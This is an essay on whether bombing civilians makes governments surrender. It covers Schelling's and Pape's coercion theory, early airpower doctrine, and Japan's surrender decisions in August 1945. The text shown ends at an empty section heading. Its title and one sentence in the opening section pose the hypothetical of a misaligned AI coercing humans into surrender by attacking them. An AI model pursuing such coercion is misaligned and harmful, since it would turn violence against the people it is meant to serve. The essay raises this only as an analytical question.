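# Does bombing civilians make governments surrender? Japan in 1945, the wider record, and an attacking AI

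## What is a punishment campaign, and why was it expected to work?

In a punishment campaign, an attacker tries to make a government give in by hurting the people it governs. The attacker may bomb cities or target the food, electricity and water supplies that civilians depend on. Aircraft made this practical on a large scale, and states have tried it repeatedly since the First World War. The most disputed case is Japan's surrender in August 1945, which came within days of two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. Historians still disagree about which of these persuaded the Japanese government to surrender. A related hypothetical question is whether a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could get humans to surrender by attacking them.

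### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling used "brute force" for taking or destroying a thing, whatever the opponent chooses. He used "coercion" for using threats or limited force to make an opponent hand it over while it could still resist. *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape, gives an example of each. The Allies beat Germany by brute force, since by early May 1945 its government could no longer organise any concerted resistance to occupation. They coerced Italy, which surrendered in September 1943, when they held only a tiny part of the Italian mainland.

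Some coercion aims only to keep an opponent from acting, which is deterrence. Coercion meant to make it change what it is already doing needed a name, and Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, coined "compellence". In June 1945, for instance, French troops had occupied a corner of northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman got them out by telling Charles de Gaulle that American supplies to the French army would stop until they left. Compellence is usually the harder job. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait. A compeller has to start something, keep it up until the other side moves, set a deadline, and make clear how much movement is enough. (Pape uses "coercion" for what Schelling called compellence, which can confuse anyone reading the two together.)

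Pape sorts coercive strategies by what the attacker tries to change in the target's calculations. Punishment makes holding out more painful by hurting civilians, as Germany tried to do to Britain with the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket. A risk strategy threatens the same targets but destroys them gradually, so that the worst damage is always still to come; an air force might black out one town, pause for talks, and then black out two. Denial convinces the opponent that its military strategy cannot succeed. American bombing did this in 1972 when, together with the South Vietnamese army, it stopped North Vietnam's conventional invasion of the South. Decapitation attacks leaders and their communications to topple or paralyse a government. A recent example is the air strike that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of the war of 2026, which Just Security's *Strategic Attack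 on Iran* (2026) discusses at length.

Coercion also requires an assurance, which is the coercer's promise that the pain will stop, and no worse will follow, if the target complies. Planners of bombing campaigns have often neglected this. In Schelling's example, a sentry warns that he will shoot if you take one more step. The warning works only if you also believe that he won't shoot if you stop.

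### The early case for bombing cities

Strategic airpower is bombing meant to change an enemy's policy, or win the war, on its own. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, traces the idea to a desperate wish never to repeat the stalemate of the Western Front. Aircraft could fly over the trenches, but it was less obvious what they should do on the other side. The first British answer depended a good deal on how little they could carry.

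In the *Tenth Supplement to The London Gazette*, Major-General Hugh Trenchard (1919) reported on the bombers he had commanded against Germany in the last five months of the First World War. He had considered two plans: destroying one industrial centre at a time, or hitting as many towns as his aircraft could reach. He chose the second partly because he lacked the aircraft for the first, which, given the weather, would have taken even a larger force another four or five years of war. But he also thought the second plan was better in itself, because people would not feel safe in any town and the Germans would have to defend all of them. He wrote that the "moral effect" of bombing, meaning its effect on morale, stood to the material effect "in a proportion of 20 to 1".

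Trenchard put that ratio in without a calculation. For the effect on German morale he pointed to captured letters. His force had dropped 550 tons of bombs between June and November 1918, about 220 of them on enemy airfields, which left some 330 tons for everything else, including railways, blast furnaces and about forty named places. That is a small experiment on which to rest a large claim. It was a popular claim all the same. The Spectator (1919) thought that most Londoners, from their own experience of air raids, would agree with him. (The Londoners had indeed been frightened, and Britain had fought on.)

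Later research has cast doubt on the ratio. In *Biplanes and Bombsights*, George Williams (1999) compared the wartime claims with surveys that British and American intelligence teams made after the Armistice. The bombing had done far less damage than the Air Ministry reported, and Britain had lost far more aircrew and aircraft than the ministry admitted. Trenchard's own headquarters had written all the reports on his campaign. After the war, moral effect became the main argument for keeping the Royal Air Force as a separate service. The argument was convenient because nobody had measured fear the way surveyors could measure physical damage. The French air staff had given moral effect no weight when planning joint raids with the British in 1916, and chose targets for the material damage the raids could do to German iron and steel.

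The Italian general Giulio Douhet developed this hope into a theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that an air force should first destroy the enemy's aircraft, preferably on the ground, where they are easy to find. After that it could strike anything. He thought defence was hopeless because the attacker chooses where to strike, so the defender would need a force equal to the attacker's at every place worth defending. He imagined an air force of about a thousand aircraft in fifty bombing units, each able to flatten an area 500 metres across, so that the force could destroy fifty targets in a single flight.

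Douhet then described a single bombing unit dropping some 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs on a city centre within a few minutes. Fires spread through the night while the gas keeps everyone away, and by the next day the city has stopped functioning. When the news reaches other towns, people who have not yet seen a bomb flee to the countryside, because ten, twenty or fifty towns could be bombed the same way in a day. Work stops too. In a passage that Air Force Magazine's *Apocalypse Then* (2013) reprints, Douhet supposed that a factory's workforce would break up after seeing one machine shop destroyed, even if hardly anyone died. He expected that the people "would rise up and demand an end to the war" before their army and navy had time to mobilise. He thought such wars might prove more humane than earlier ones, because they could be decided quickly, with less bloodshed.

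In this theory, bombing causes fear, fear leads to flight and idle factories, these lead to public pressure or revolt, and that pressure makes the government surrender. Douhet's evidence for the first step came from Brescia, where a mourner at a funeral for air-raid victims mistook a bird for an aeroplane and set off a panic. This is good evidence that bombing frightens people, but it doesn't show that frightened people turn on their own government, or that a government would listen if they did. The theory depends on those later steps. Just Security notes that the American survey of 1945 found that the wartime bombing of Germany had sharply lowered civilian morale without producing political collapse or surrender.

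Trenchard's argument depended less than Douhet's on civilians demanding peace. Raids that forced Germany to pull fighters and guns back from the front would help the Allied armies either way. That part of his argument is closer to denial, and it could be right even if the twenty-to-one ratio was nonsense.

### Why the threat matters more than the damage

Douhet said an air force should inflict the greatest damage in the shortest time. Schelling gave almost the opposite advice, arguing that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, whereas the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve".

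Schelling argues that killing a city's inhabitants helps an attacker only if someone changes their behavior to avoid more killing, since the killing does not in itself move a border or disarm a soldier. The attacker's leverage therefore consists entirely of what it has not yet destroyed, because that is all the victim can still save by giving in. In his clearest example, an American army held Mexico City in 1847 and largely spared it, and the United States got everything it wanted from the war in exchange for the city. The Mexican government knew what could happen to the city because it had seen the shelling of Vera Cruz.

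Vera Cruz also shows a problem with the argument. A threat that nobody has ever carried out may not be believed, so coercers often hurt some people to frighten others. Schelling read the atomic bombs this way. He wrote that the bomb on Hiroshima was a threat aimed at all of Japan, and that its political target was "the survivors in Tokyo".

For this to work, the attacker has to know what the other side values. The victim has to know what the attacker wants, and has to believe that refusing will bring more pain and that complying will prevent it. If the bombs will fall anyway, the victim gains nothing by complying. Such assurances often fail, and without them even a very brutal campaign can be poor coercion. Pape's phrase for the mistake is to "kill the hostage". Just Security describes a similar mistake in Iran in 2026, where killing the Supreme Leader on the first night used up the campaign's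 greatest leverage before any bargaining had begun, and signalled to the regime that its survival was at stake.

Douhet and Schelling disagree about how punishment works, though their shared use of the word tends to hide this. Schelling expects a government to give in after weighing what it may lose next. Douhet expects the population's nerve to break, and a sudden, enormous blow might well achieve that better than a slow campaign. Pape argues in a footnote that if targets are rational, a campaign that inflicts all its pain up front should never work, and that those who design such campaigns rely partly on grief, anger and frustration to produce a surrender that rational calculation would not.

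Schelling did not think bombing had worked this way in the European war. Aircraft carrying only conventional explosives and incendiaries could not do enough harm quickly enough to make it unnecessary to defeat the German army. In his view, nuclear weapons removed that limit because they allow a state to do monstrous harm to a country without first defeating its army.

### Pape's formula

Pape put the target's decision into one line:

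R = B p(B) − C p(C)

The symbols are these:

- R is the value of resistance to the target.
- B is the benefit the target can keep or win by resisting, usually control of territory.
- p(B) is the probability that continued resistance will secure that benefit.
- C is the cost the target may suffer if it goes on resisting.
- p(C) is the probability that it will suffer that cost.

The target resists while R is positive and concedes when R falls below zero. Some made-up numbers show how the parts interact. The units are arbitrary, so only the sign of R and the comparisons matter.

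| Situation | B | p(B) | C | p(C) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.9 | 23 |
| Punishment doubles the cost | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 | −4 |
| Denial cuts the chance of success | 100 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.9 | −7 |
| Higher stakes, cost doubled | 1,000 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 | 446 |
| Higher stakes, chance of success cut | 1,000 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.9 | 173 |

At the start the target expects to gain 50 and lose 27 by resisting, so it fights on. Doubling the harm would make it surrender, and so would cutting its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. On these numbers punishment works about as well as denial. A risk strategy, which acts on p(C), achieves little because the harm is already 90 per cent likely, and making it certain lowers R only from 23 to 20. Pape makes the same point about real wars, in which nobody doubts that the enemy is willing to bomb.

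The last two rows are more like a war for national survival. With B at 1,000, doubling the suffering hardly changes R, and the same cut in the chance of success also leaves R above zero. To push R below zero by punishment alone, the attacker would have to raise C from 30 to more than 555, over eighteen times the original suffering. By denial alone, it would have to bring p(B) below 0.027, leaving the target almost no hope of success. But if p(B) reaches zero, B drops out of the sum, and R is −27 however much the target cares about what it is fighting for. Suffering that was bearable while the target had some chance of winning becomes pointless. Punishment, by contrast, always has to outweigh the stakes. Pape argues that conventional bombs seldom can, and he tests this by comparing air campaigns since the First World War. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he thinks can raise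 C above almost any B.

The formula leaves out domestic politics and psychology, which Pape sets aside on purpose. It therefore treats the state as one person with a single R, although a war cabinet may hold several people with different estimates of every term. It also assumes that a state that surrenders loses only the benefit it gives up. Pape says in his text that this is often false, since a beaten government may expect its own overthrow, or worse. If we call that extra loss S, the target concedes only when R falls below −S. If S is 20, the targets in the second and third rows, where R is −4 and −7, both fight on. A believable assurance about the government's fate makes S smaller, so it can achieve some of what planners usually try to achieve with more bombs.

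### Telling a coerced surrender from a defeat

Wars end for many reasons, so an attacker that bombed cities and then won may be wrong to credit the bombing. Bombing civilians worked as punishment only if the target gave in while it could still fight, and did so because its civilians were suffering.

The first comes from Pape, who says coercion has failed if a government submits only after complete defeat, even though the coercer has won the war. He calls a surrender long before defeat an outstanding success and one shortly before defeat a minor success. By this standard, Italy's surrender in 1943 counts as successful coercion, but Germany's in 1945 does not, even though many German cities had burned by then.

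The second question, whether civilian suffering caused the concession, is harder to answer because a government that is losing its cities is often losing its army in the same months. Pape's 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil* compares the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965–68 with that of 1972. The earlier campaign killed more civilians and did more economic damage, but won no concessions. The later one got the North to negotiate and stopped its operations in the South for several years. North Vietnam could still fight in 1972, so the answer to the first question is yes. But civilian suffering is a poor explanation for the concession, since the earlier campaign caused more of it and failed. A better explanation is that the North had switched from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and ground troops could stop.

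Writers who skip one of the questions can contradict themselves about the same case. In *Bombing to Win*, a 2022 article that takes its title from the Pape book it criticises, Simon Mace argues that denial failed in the Pacific war because Japan surrendered only after a decisive American victory, but then credits the surrender to the punishment of Japan's civilians. These claims conflict. If Japan was already beaten in the way Germany was, its surrender was not a success for any kind of coercion, including punishment. If it could still fight, as Pape holds, then denial is again a possible explanation, and the cause of the surrender has to be found in what Japan's leaders knew and feared in August 1945.

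## What choice did Japan's leaders face in August 1945?

By July 1945 Japan had lost the war at sea and in the air. Its navy had admitted in October 1944 that it no longer had a fleet capable of attacking, and American bombers could reach almost any Japanese city. But the army at home was largely intact. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) counted 2.5 million combat-equipped troops and 9,000 kamikaze aircraft in the home islands at the surrender. By Pape's test Japan could still resist, and its leaders spent the summer arguing about what they could get in return for ending the war.

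### Blockade and fire

Japan depended on ships even to move goods between its own regions. By August 1945 sinkings and mines had halted organised coastal shipping and cut food imports to almost nothing. The historian Richard Frank reports in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* (2015) that the average diet fell from about 2,000 calories a day in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945. Nearly half the population lived on Honshu from Tokyo westward, while the surplus food came from Hokkaido, northern Honshu and parts of Kyushu. Only the railways could still carry food in bulk, and their capacity was limited. On 11 August the American bomber force received new orders to put railways ahead of cities, and the Survey's analysts later thought that about two days of attacks could have crippled the rail system. Frank argues that losing the railways would have put about half of all Japanese in danger of starving.

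The great fire raids began on the night of 9–10 March 1945, when nearly 300 B-29 bombers dropped incendiaries on Tokyo from low altitude and burned out about sixteen square miles. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) estimated that the raid killed or injured about 185,000 people. Most estimates of the dead alone range from 80,000 to 100,000. By August the bombers had burned large parts of more than sixty cities. The Survey estimated that air attacks, including the two atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 civilians in total.

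Japan did not surrender in the nearly five months between the Tokyo raid and Hiroshima. The cabinet in office during the raid fell on 5 April, four days after the Americans landed on Okinawa, and the next cabinet decided in June to fight to the end.

### Who had to agree

The decision lay first with the six members of the Supreme Council, which the previous government had set up in August 1944 to bring the armed services and the civilian ministers together. By 9 August 1945 all six were willing to end the war on some terms, but they disagreed about which.

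| Member | Post | Conditions he wanted on 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| Kantaro Suzuki | Prime Minister | One: the Emperor keeps his position |
| Shigenori Togo | Foreign Minister | One |
| Mitsumasa Yonai | Navy Minister | One |
| Korechika Anami | Army Minister | Four: also no occupation, self-disarmament, and Japanese trials of war criminals |
| Yoshijiro Umezu | Army Chief of Staff | Four |
| Soemu Toyoda | Navy Chief of Staff | Four |

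The Council acted only when all six members agreed, and the full cabinet then had to agree too. The leaders then took the gravest matters to an imperial conference, held before Emperor Hirohito. He normally stayed silent, and his presence gave the decision his sanction. Between meetings he relied on his chief political adviser, Koichi Kido, the Lord Keeper of the Privy Seal.

The army could also legally bring down a government. In an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute (1955), the historian Robert Butow explains that no cabinet could hold office without an army minister and a navy minister, and that the services chose them. If the army disliked a policy, its minister could resign and the army could refuse to name a replacement. Seeking peace was also physically dangerous. Suzuki said after the war that assassins would probably have tried to kill him if he had done so openly.

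Testimony like Suzuki's needs some care because the Survey relied heavily on interviews with Japanese leaders, who by then had good reason to say that they had wanted peace all along. Togo had nearly refused his post in April because he doubted that Suzuki would work for peace, and Butow concludes that nobody could ever be sure what Suzuki would say next. Anami's conduct is easier to interpret. He could have brought down the cabinet at any point in August by resigning, but he stayed, which Butow takes as a sign that he accepted the need for some kind of negotiated peace.

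### Ketsu-go and the kokutai

The army's plan, Ketsu-go, was to coerce the United States into settling for much less than unconditional surrender. Army planners believed that the Americans had enormous material strength but brittle morale, and that they might accept such terms if Japan defeated the first landing or killed enough Americans during it.

Japanese officers correctly worked out from the range of fighters based on Okinawa that the Americans would probably land in southern Kyushu. The landing was planned for 1 November. By August Japan had fourteen divisions and eleven brigades on the island, while American planners had expected six divisions at the time of the landing and eight to ten eventually. From 9 July onward the Americans learned of the real build-up from intercepted radio messages, and on 29 July General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might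 not outnumber the defenders. MacArthur still wanted to go ahead, but the navy's leaders did not, and Frank thinks the invasion was in serious doubt.

Ketsu-go's great weakness was that it depended on an invasion. If the Americans stayed offshore and kept bombing and starving the country, the army had no way to inflict heavy losses on them.

At the Supreme Council meeting on 6 June, only Togo spoke against a policy of fighting to the end. An imperial conference approved the policy two days later, although staff papers prepared for the conference forecast a collapse in the food supply.

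The same policy narrowed Japan's war aims, as the historian Junichiro Shoji points out in *The Japanese Termination of War in WW II* (2015). The cabinet dropped the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, Japan's name for its wartime empire, and kept only the aims of preserving the kokutai and defending the homeland. Suzuki later said he saw this as a first step towards peace, because any settlement that kept the kokutai would now count as achieving Japan's purpose. Army officers thought the Allies would respect the kokutai only after losing a battle on the beaches.

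Nobody had settled what the kokutai meant, either. It could mean the imperial house, which might survive in a constitutional monarchy, or the Emperor's sovereign powers, which no foreign commander could be allowed to limit. This ambiguity delayed the surrender for several days in August.

### The approach to Moscow

Togo's alternative was diplomacy through the Soviet Union, which had a neutrality pact with Japan. Moscow had announced in April that it would not renew the pact, but it still had a year to run. In mid-May the Supreme Council agreed to try to keep the Soviets out of the war and, if other approaches failed, to ask them to mediate. Koki Hirota, a former prime minister, met the Soviet ambassador four times in June, but the ambassador then declined further meetings, citing illness.

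On 22 June (the Survey gives the 20th) the Emperor summoned the Supreme Council and told its members to look for a way to end the war as well as a way to fight it. On 12 July Togo cabled Naotake Sato, Japan's ambassador in Moscow, that the Emperor wanted to send Prince Fumimaro Konoe, another former prime minister, as a special envoy.

Sato told Togo he thought the idea was hopeless. He kept asking what terms Japan would accept, and Togo could not answer because the government had never agreed on any. When Sato suggested surrendering unconditionally except for preserving the imperial house, Togo refused. Konoe testified after the war that the Emperor had secretly told him to take whatever terms he could get. Togo's cables show no such flexibility, and they are better evidence because he wrote them at the time.

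The Soviets had no intention of mediating. At Yalta in February, Stalin had promised the Americans and British that he would enter the war against Japan within two or three months of Germany's defeat. American codebreakers were reading the cables between Togo and Sato, but historians disagree about what the Americans should have concluded from them. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Gar Alperovitz thinks the Emperor was ready to surrender if the Allies softened their demand. Frank replies that a promise to keep the throne would not have been enough, since Togo had turned down exactly that. Frank's argument is stronger, at least for mid-July.

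### 26 July to 8 August

The United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July. It required Japan to give up its empire, disarm, accept occupation and face trials of its war criminals. In return, Japanese soldiers could go home, and the occupation would end once Japan had a peaceful government freely chosen by its people. The alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". The declaration mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the Emperor. An earlier American draft had promised that the dynasty could continue, but Secretary of State James Byrnes persuaded President Truman to remove the promise.

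According to *Japan's Longest Day* (Hando, 1968), the Supreme Council met at 10:30 the next morning to discuss the declaration. Stalin had not signed it, so Togo wanted to hear from Moscow first, and the cabinet agreed to say nothing for the time being. On 28 July, however, Suzuki told reporters that the government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word literally means "kill with silence", and it can mean anything from withholding comment to ignoring something with contempt. Translators have argued over it ever since, but Suzuki also said that Japan would fight to the end, and the Allies took his remarks as a rejection. Togo was privately telling Sato that the government was studying the text carefully.

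At about 8:15 on the morning of 6 August, the first atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people at once. Japan's leaders learned that the bomb was atomic from a statement by Truman that Japanese radio monitors picked up. The army refused to believe it without an investigation. Toyoda argued that the Americans could not have much radioactive material, and so could not have many more bombs. These doubts had some basis, because Japan's own bomb programme had shown how hard the material was to make.

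Togo failed to persuade the cabinet to accept the Potsdam terms. On 8 August he saw the Emperor, who agreed that the war had to end soon, though he was willing to seek better terms if that caused no delay. Togo and Suzuki then agreed that the Supreme Council should meet the next day. According to this account, from a Foreign Ministry compilation translated by the National Security Archive, the leaders had planned their meeting before anyone in Tokyo knew of a Soviet attack. In the Survey's account, Suzuki called the meeting on the morning of the 9th, after the news had arrived.

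### 9 August and the first imperial decision

The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and, as the U.S. State Department records, joined the Potsdam Declaration the same day. In the early hours of 9 August, Tokyo heard that Soviet troops were attacking Manchuria. Japanese commanders there underestimated the attack, reporting three infantry divisions and two armoured brigades when there were fifteen divisions and eight brigades. They entirely missed another invasion from the west.

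Suzuki saw the Emperor at about 7:00, and the Supreme Council met at 10:00 or shortly afterwards. The second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki at about 11:00, immediately killing at least 39,000 people, and the news arrived while the council's six members were still talking. They ended the meeting split three against three.

The three extra conditions, that there be no occupation and that the army disarm itself and judge its own crimes, would have left the Allies little power to remake Japan. American intelligence analysts had guessed in July that the army would accept only a peace that protected its honour and let it rise again one day, and the four conditions fit that guess well. Butow, however, thinks the demands were not unreasonable given the mood of the troops, whom the generals had to persuade to lay down their arms.

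The cabinet took up the question at 14:30. Anami told the ministers that the Americans had a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next. The figure came from a captured fighter pilot, who had given it under torture. The Americans expected to have a third bomb ready some time after 17 August. By the Survey's count, nine ministers favoured one condition, three favoured four conditions, and three wanted something in between. The cabinet's decision had to be unanimous, so it remained deadlocked.

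After the morning session, Suzuki told Kido that the Supreme Council had settled on four conditions, and Kido at first accepted this. That afternoon Konoe, the Emperor's brother Prince Takamatsu and the former foreign minister Mamoru Shigemitsu convinced Kido that the Allies would treat four conditions as a refusal. The Emperor then came to support one condition too. Frank calls this arguably the most critical moment of the whole process.

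Suzuki called an imperial conference without an agreement for it to approve. It met in the palace air-raid shelter from 23:55 to 02:10, according to an army record held by JACAR, Japan's archive of Asian history, *Parliamentary official meeting historical material* (1945). If this record is right, the Survey puts Suzuki's request for a decision too late, at around 3:00. Umezu said that the army could still hit an invasion hard, and that the Soviet attack, though unwelcome, did not invalidate the plan. Kiichiro Hiranuma, the president of the Privy Council, warned about hunger and unrest. Suzuki then asked the Emperor to choose, which no prime minister had done before. The Emperor backed Togo, saying that more war would destroy the nation and that the military's performance had fallen far short of its plans.

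The cabinet ratified the decision, and at about 7:00 on 10 August Tokyo cabled its offer to the Allies. But Togo's condition had expanded overnight at Hiranuma's urging, and Japan now accepted the Potsdam terms only if they did not prejudice "the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". This was the broad reading of the kokutai, and Frank argues it would have let the Emperor veto the occupation's reforms.

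### The Byrnes reply and the second decision

Byrnes avoided a direct yes or no. He replied that the Emperor and the government would be "subject to" the Allied Supreme Commander, and that the Japanese people would freely choose their form of government. Tokyo picked up the text from an American broadcast at about 4:00 on 12 August, and the official copy arrived at about 7:00 on the 13th. Truman had meanwhile ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority.

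This assurance was vague enough for each side in Tokyo to find what it expected. Umezu and Toyoda warned the Emperor that acceptance would make Japan practically a "slave nation". Suzuki wavered, then saw it as a "dim hope in the dark". Shoji stresses a telegram from Japan's minister in Sweden, which arrived on 13 August with press reports that the Americans had overridden Soviet objections to keeping the Emperor. But the Emperor was already confident. He had told Anami the day before that he had "conclusive proof", though what it was remains unclear.

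On 13 August, thirteen ministers favoured acceptance and three opposed it. Suzuki needed both chiefs of staff to sign a request for another imperial conference, and they refused. At about 23:00 they were still pressing Togo to ask the Americans for a clearer answer when Vice Admiral Takijiro Onishi of the naval staff arrived. He had just seen Prince Takamatsu, who had told him that the Emperor had made up his mind, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Actual Situation At the Time of Surrender* (1946).

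Suzuki got round the missing signatures by asking the Emperor, at about 8:00 on 14 August, to call the conference himself, which the Emperor could do at any time. It began at 10:00 according to the Survey, or at 10:50 according to the government's director of information. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda again argued for seeking a clearer answer, and for fighting on if none came. The Emperor said he found the reply acceptable and offered to announce the decision to the nation by radio. The cabinet ratified this decision too, and the government cabled its final acceptance.

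### The coup and the broadcast

That night a group of middle-ranking officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to stop the surrender. They killed the commander of the Imperial Guards Division, forged orders in his name and seized the palace grounds. They searched for hours for the recording of the Emperor's speech, which he had made at about 23:00, but did not find it. Their plan depended on senior officers joining them, and none did. Anami withheld his support and killed himself before morning. The general commanding the Tokyo region persuaded the rebels to return to barracks, and the coup was over by about 8:00. The National Archives of Japan's *The Imperial rescript ending the War* records that the radio broadcast the Emperor's announcement at noon on 15 August.

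The fighting could end only if Japan's forces obeyed the order to surrender. Frank treats their obedience as a separate step from the decision in Tokyo, possibly with different causes. The senior commanders in China and Southeast Asia had signalled that they would not comply. The Emperor sent three princes to the overseas commands and issued a second rescript, to the armed forces, on 17 August. It took several days for the leaders in Tokyo to be sure that the armies abroad would lay down their arms.

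## How strong is the case that the atomic bombs ended the war?

The Emperor broke the deadlock in Tokyo twice, on 10 and 14 August, and the army gave way only after he had spoken. Anyone who credits the atomic bombs with the surrender therefore has to show that they led him to step in, or led others to ask him to. The argument rests mainly on three works that don't all make the same claim: Butow's *Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1954), the Japanese historian Sadao Asada's article *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998), and Frank's *Downfall* (1999).

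Butow gives the bombs the least credit. In his essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, he calls the usual emphasis on the bombs and the Soviet attack "quite misleading", because a few men close to the throne had been looking for a way out of the war for years. By 1943, Kido had seen that only the Emperor's influence could bring the military to accept a negotiated peace. In Butow's account, the bombs and the Soviet attack together produced a shock great enough for a normally silent Emperor to speak. He does not try to separate their effects, so his account gives little support to the view that the bombs mattered most.

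Asada ranks the bombs first. He argues that the bomb was more of a surprise than the Soviet attack and that it threatened the Japanese homeland directly, while the Soviet army struck in Manchuria. In his view, the Emperor was "Japan's foremost peace advocate" from 7 August. Frank agreed in *Downfall* that the bombs influenced the Emperor more than the Soviet attack did, though he thought the Emperor still wavered over terms. Both rely heavily on events on 7 and 8 August, when Japan's leaders knew about Hiroshima but not yet about the Soviet attack. A change of mind on those two days would therefore be strong evidence that the bomb caused it.

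### Three ways a bomb could persuade

The bomb could have worked as punishment, by making leaders afraid of losing more cities. It could have worked as denial, by convincing them that an enemy with such weapons had no need to invade, which would make Ketsu-go, the plan to resist an invasion, useless. Or it could have worked as an excuse, by letting the army yield to a new invention without admitting that its soldiers had lost.

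An excuse reduces S, the extra loss that leaders expect from surrendering, which in Tokyo could mean disgrace, mutiny or assassination. It doesn't change any of the terms in Pape's formula, which does not include S.

Punishment and denial are hard to separate here. The Americans could stay offshore only because they could keep destroying cities from the air, so a leader who gave up on Ketsu-go for that reason was also taking the destruction into account. But punishment works only on someone who cares what happens to the cities or what their inhabitants may do next, while a general who cared about neither could still conclude that his plan was useless.

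### What changed on 7 and 8 August

Asada starts with the cabinet meeting on the afternoon of 7 August, where he says Togo proposed considering surrender at once on the Potsdam terms, because the new weapon gave the military "ample grounds for ending the war". The story has spread widely, including to History News Network's *Did the Atomic Bomb End the Pacific War?* In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2007) traced it to one witness, the chief cabinet secretary Hisatsune Sakomizu, who told it to interrogators after the war. Togo's memoirs cover the meeting in a few lines and mention no such proposal. When an interviewer put Sakomizu's version to him, Togo answered only that he had reported the American broadcasts, which threatened more bombs unless Japan made peace. Frank repeats the story in *Downfall*, but according to Hasegawa's notes he took it from Asada,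 so his account is not independent confirmation.

Asada replied to Hasegawa in an exchange of letters, *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*. He had relied on a Foreign Ministry collection of documents edited by Ken Kurihara, the ministry's archivist, who presumably had access to Togo. Asada also pointed out that everyone in this dispute depends heavily on memoirs and interrogations because the Japanese government systematically destroyed its records in the weeks before MacArthur arrived. That is a fair point, but Kurihara's account is second-hand, and Togo had good reason after the war to claim that he had urged surrender as early as possible. If he did not claim to have urged it on 7 August, even when an interviewer invited him to, it probably did not happen as Asada describes.

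Kido is the source for what the Emperor thought on the day after Hiroshima. His diary records an audience of thirty-five minutes, at which the Emperor gave his view of the situation and asked questions, but Kido did not write down what either of them said. Years later he recalled the Emperor saying that Japan must "bow to the inevitable" and end the war quickly, whatever happened to his own safety, to avoid another such tragedy. Hasegawa distrusts this recollection because Kido worked hard after the war to present the Emperor as his people's rescuer. The diary at least confirms that the two men talked for an unusually long time.

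The better evidence is a conversation on the morning of 8 August. According to Togo's memoirs, the Emperor told him that with such a weapon in use it was "less and less possible to continue the war", and that he wanted arrangements to end it as soon as possible. The Emperor connected the bomb with the need for peace a day before the Soviet attack. Togo wrote this later, but he had less reason than Kido to flatter the Emperor, and the other sources don't contradict him.

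In Asada's translation, the Emperor also said that Japan should not miss a chance to end the war by bargaining for better conditions. Asada inserted "with the Allied powers" in brackets after "bargaining", which makes the Emperor sound ready to deal with Washington. The Japanese version of Asada's article does not contain the insertion. Hasegawa replies that on 8 August Japan was trying to bargain only with the Soviet government. Togo later told an interviewer that he had advised the Emperor that morning to accept the Potsdam terms. When pressed, he became vague and would not rule out that he had still meant to go through Moscow.

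That night, by Sakomizu's account, Prime Minister Suzuki received the physicist Yoshio Nishina's report confirming that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic, and ordered meetings of the Supreme Council and the cabinet for the next day to discuss ending the war. Asada concludes that Suzuki had made up his mind before he heard about the Soviet attack. Hasegawa objects that Sakomizu's memoirs of 1964 and 1973 disagree about when the Soviet news came. One puts it at about 1:00 and the other at 3:00, while the journalist who phoned in the news remembered 4:00. But in both memoirs Suzuki gives his order before the news arrives, so the disagreement does little to weaken Asada's argument. Suzuki's published recollections weaken it more, because he wrote there that he had seen after Hiroshima that the war must end, but that only the Soviet attack finally convinced him that the moment had come.

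### The three-day delay and the telegram to Moscow

Hasegawa's strongest objections concern what Japan's leaders did, not what they remembered feeling. The Supreme Council did not meet until three days after Hiroshima, when the Soviets had already attacked. At 15:40 on 7 August, just after the cabinet meeting, Togo cabled Sato in Moscow that the situation was "becoming more and more pressing" and told him to get the Soviet answer at once. It is hard to see why Togo was still seeking a mediator if he had already decided to accept the Potsdam terms.

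Asada attributes the delay to some of the military members, who had other commitments and could not meet before the morning of the 9th. He calls this "criminal". Hasegawa takes the same excuse as a sign of how little urgency the bomb had created. He adds that a formal council meeting needed its own summons, so the one that met on 9 August was not legally the one Suzuki had arranged the night before. (This may explain why some sources date the summons to the 8th and others to the 9th.)

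The government's three-day delay in reacting to Hiroshima seems weaker evidence against the bomb's influence when the investigation is taken into account. On 7 August the army refused to accept that the bomb was atomic, and the cabinet agreed to wait for the experts. Nishina's report confirming that it was atomic reached Suzuki on the evening of the 8th, and he called the meetings within a few hours.

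The telegram is harder to explain away. In *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, Frank accepts that Hiroshima made Togo and his allies press harder for Soviet mediation. But he argues that the generals were the ones blocking peace, and that they had put their hopes in Ketsu-go and cared much less about the approach to Moscow. He also notes that Hasegawa offers no evidence that the Emperor and Kido saw Hiroshima as Togo did.

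The two sides are closer here than their tone suggests. Hasegawa accepts in his book that Hiroshima convinced the Emperor that the war had to end urgently, and Frank accepts that nobody had yet agreed to terms the Allies would take. At about 13:30 on 9 August, after both Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, Kido was still willing to accept the army's four conditions, which supports both of them. The bomb had made Japan's leaders want peace sooner, but the evidence from 7 and 8 August does not show that it had made any of them accept the Potsdam terms.

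### The Emperor's stated reasons

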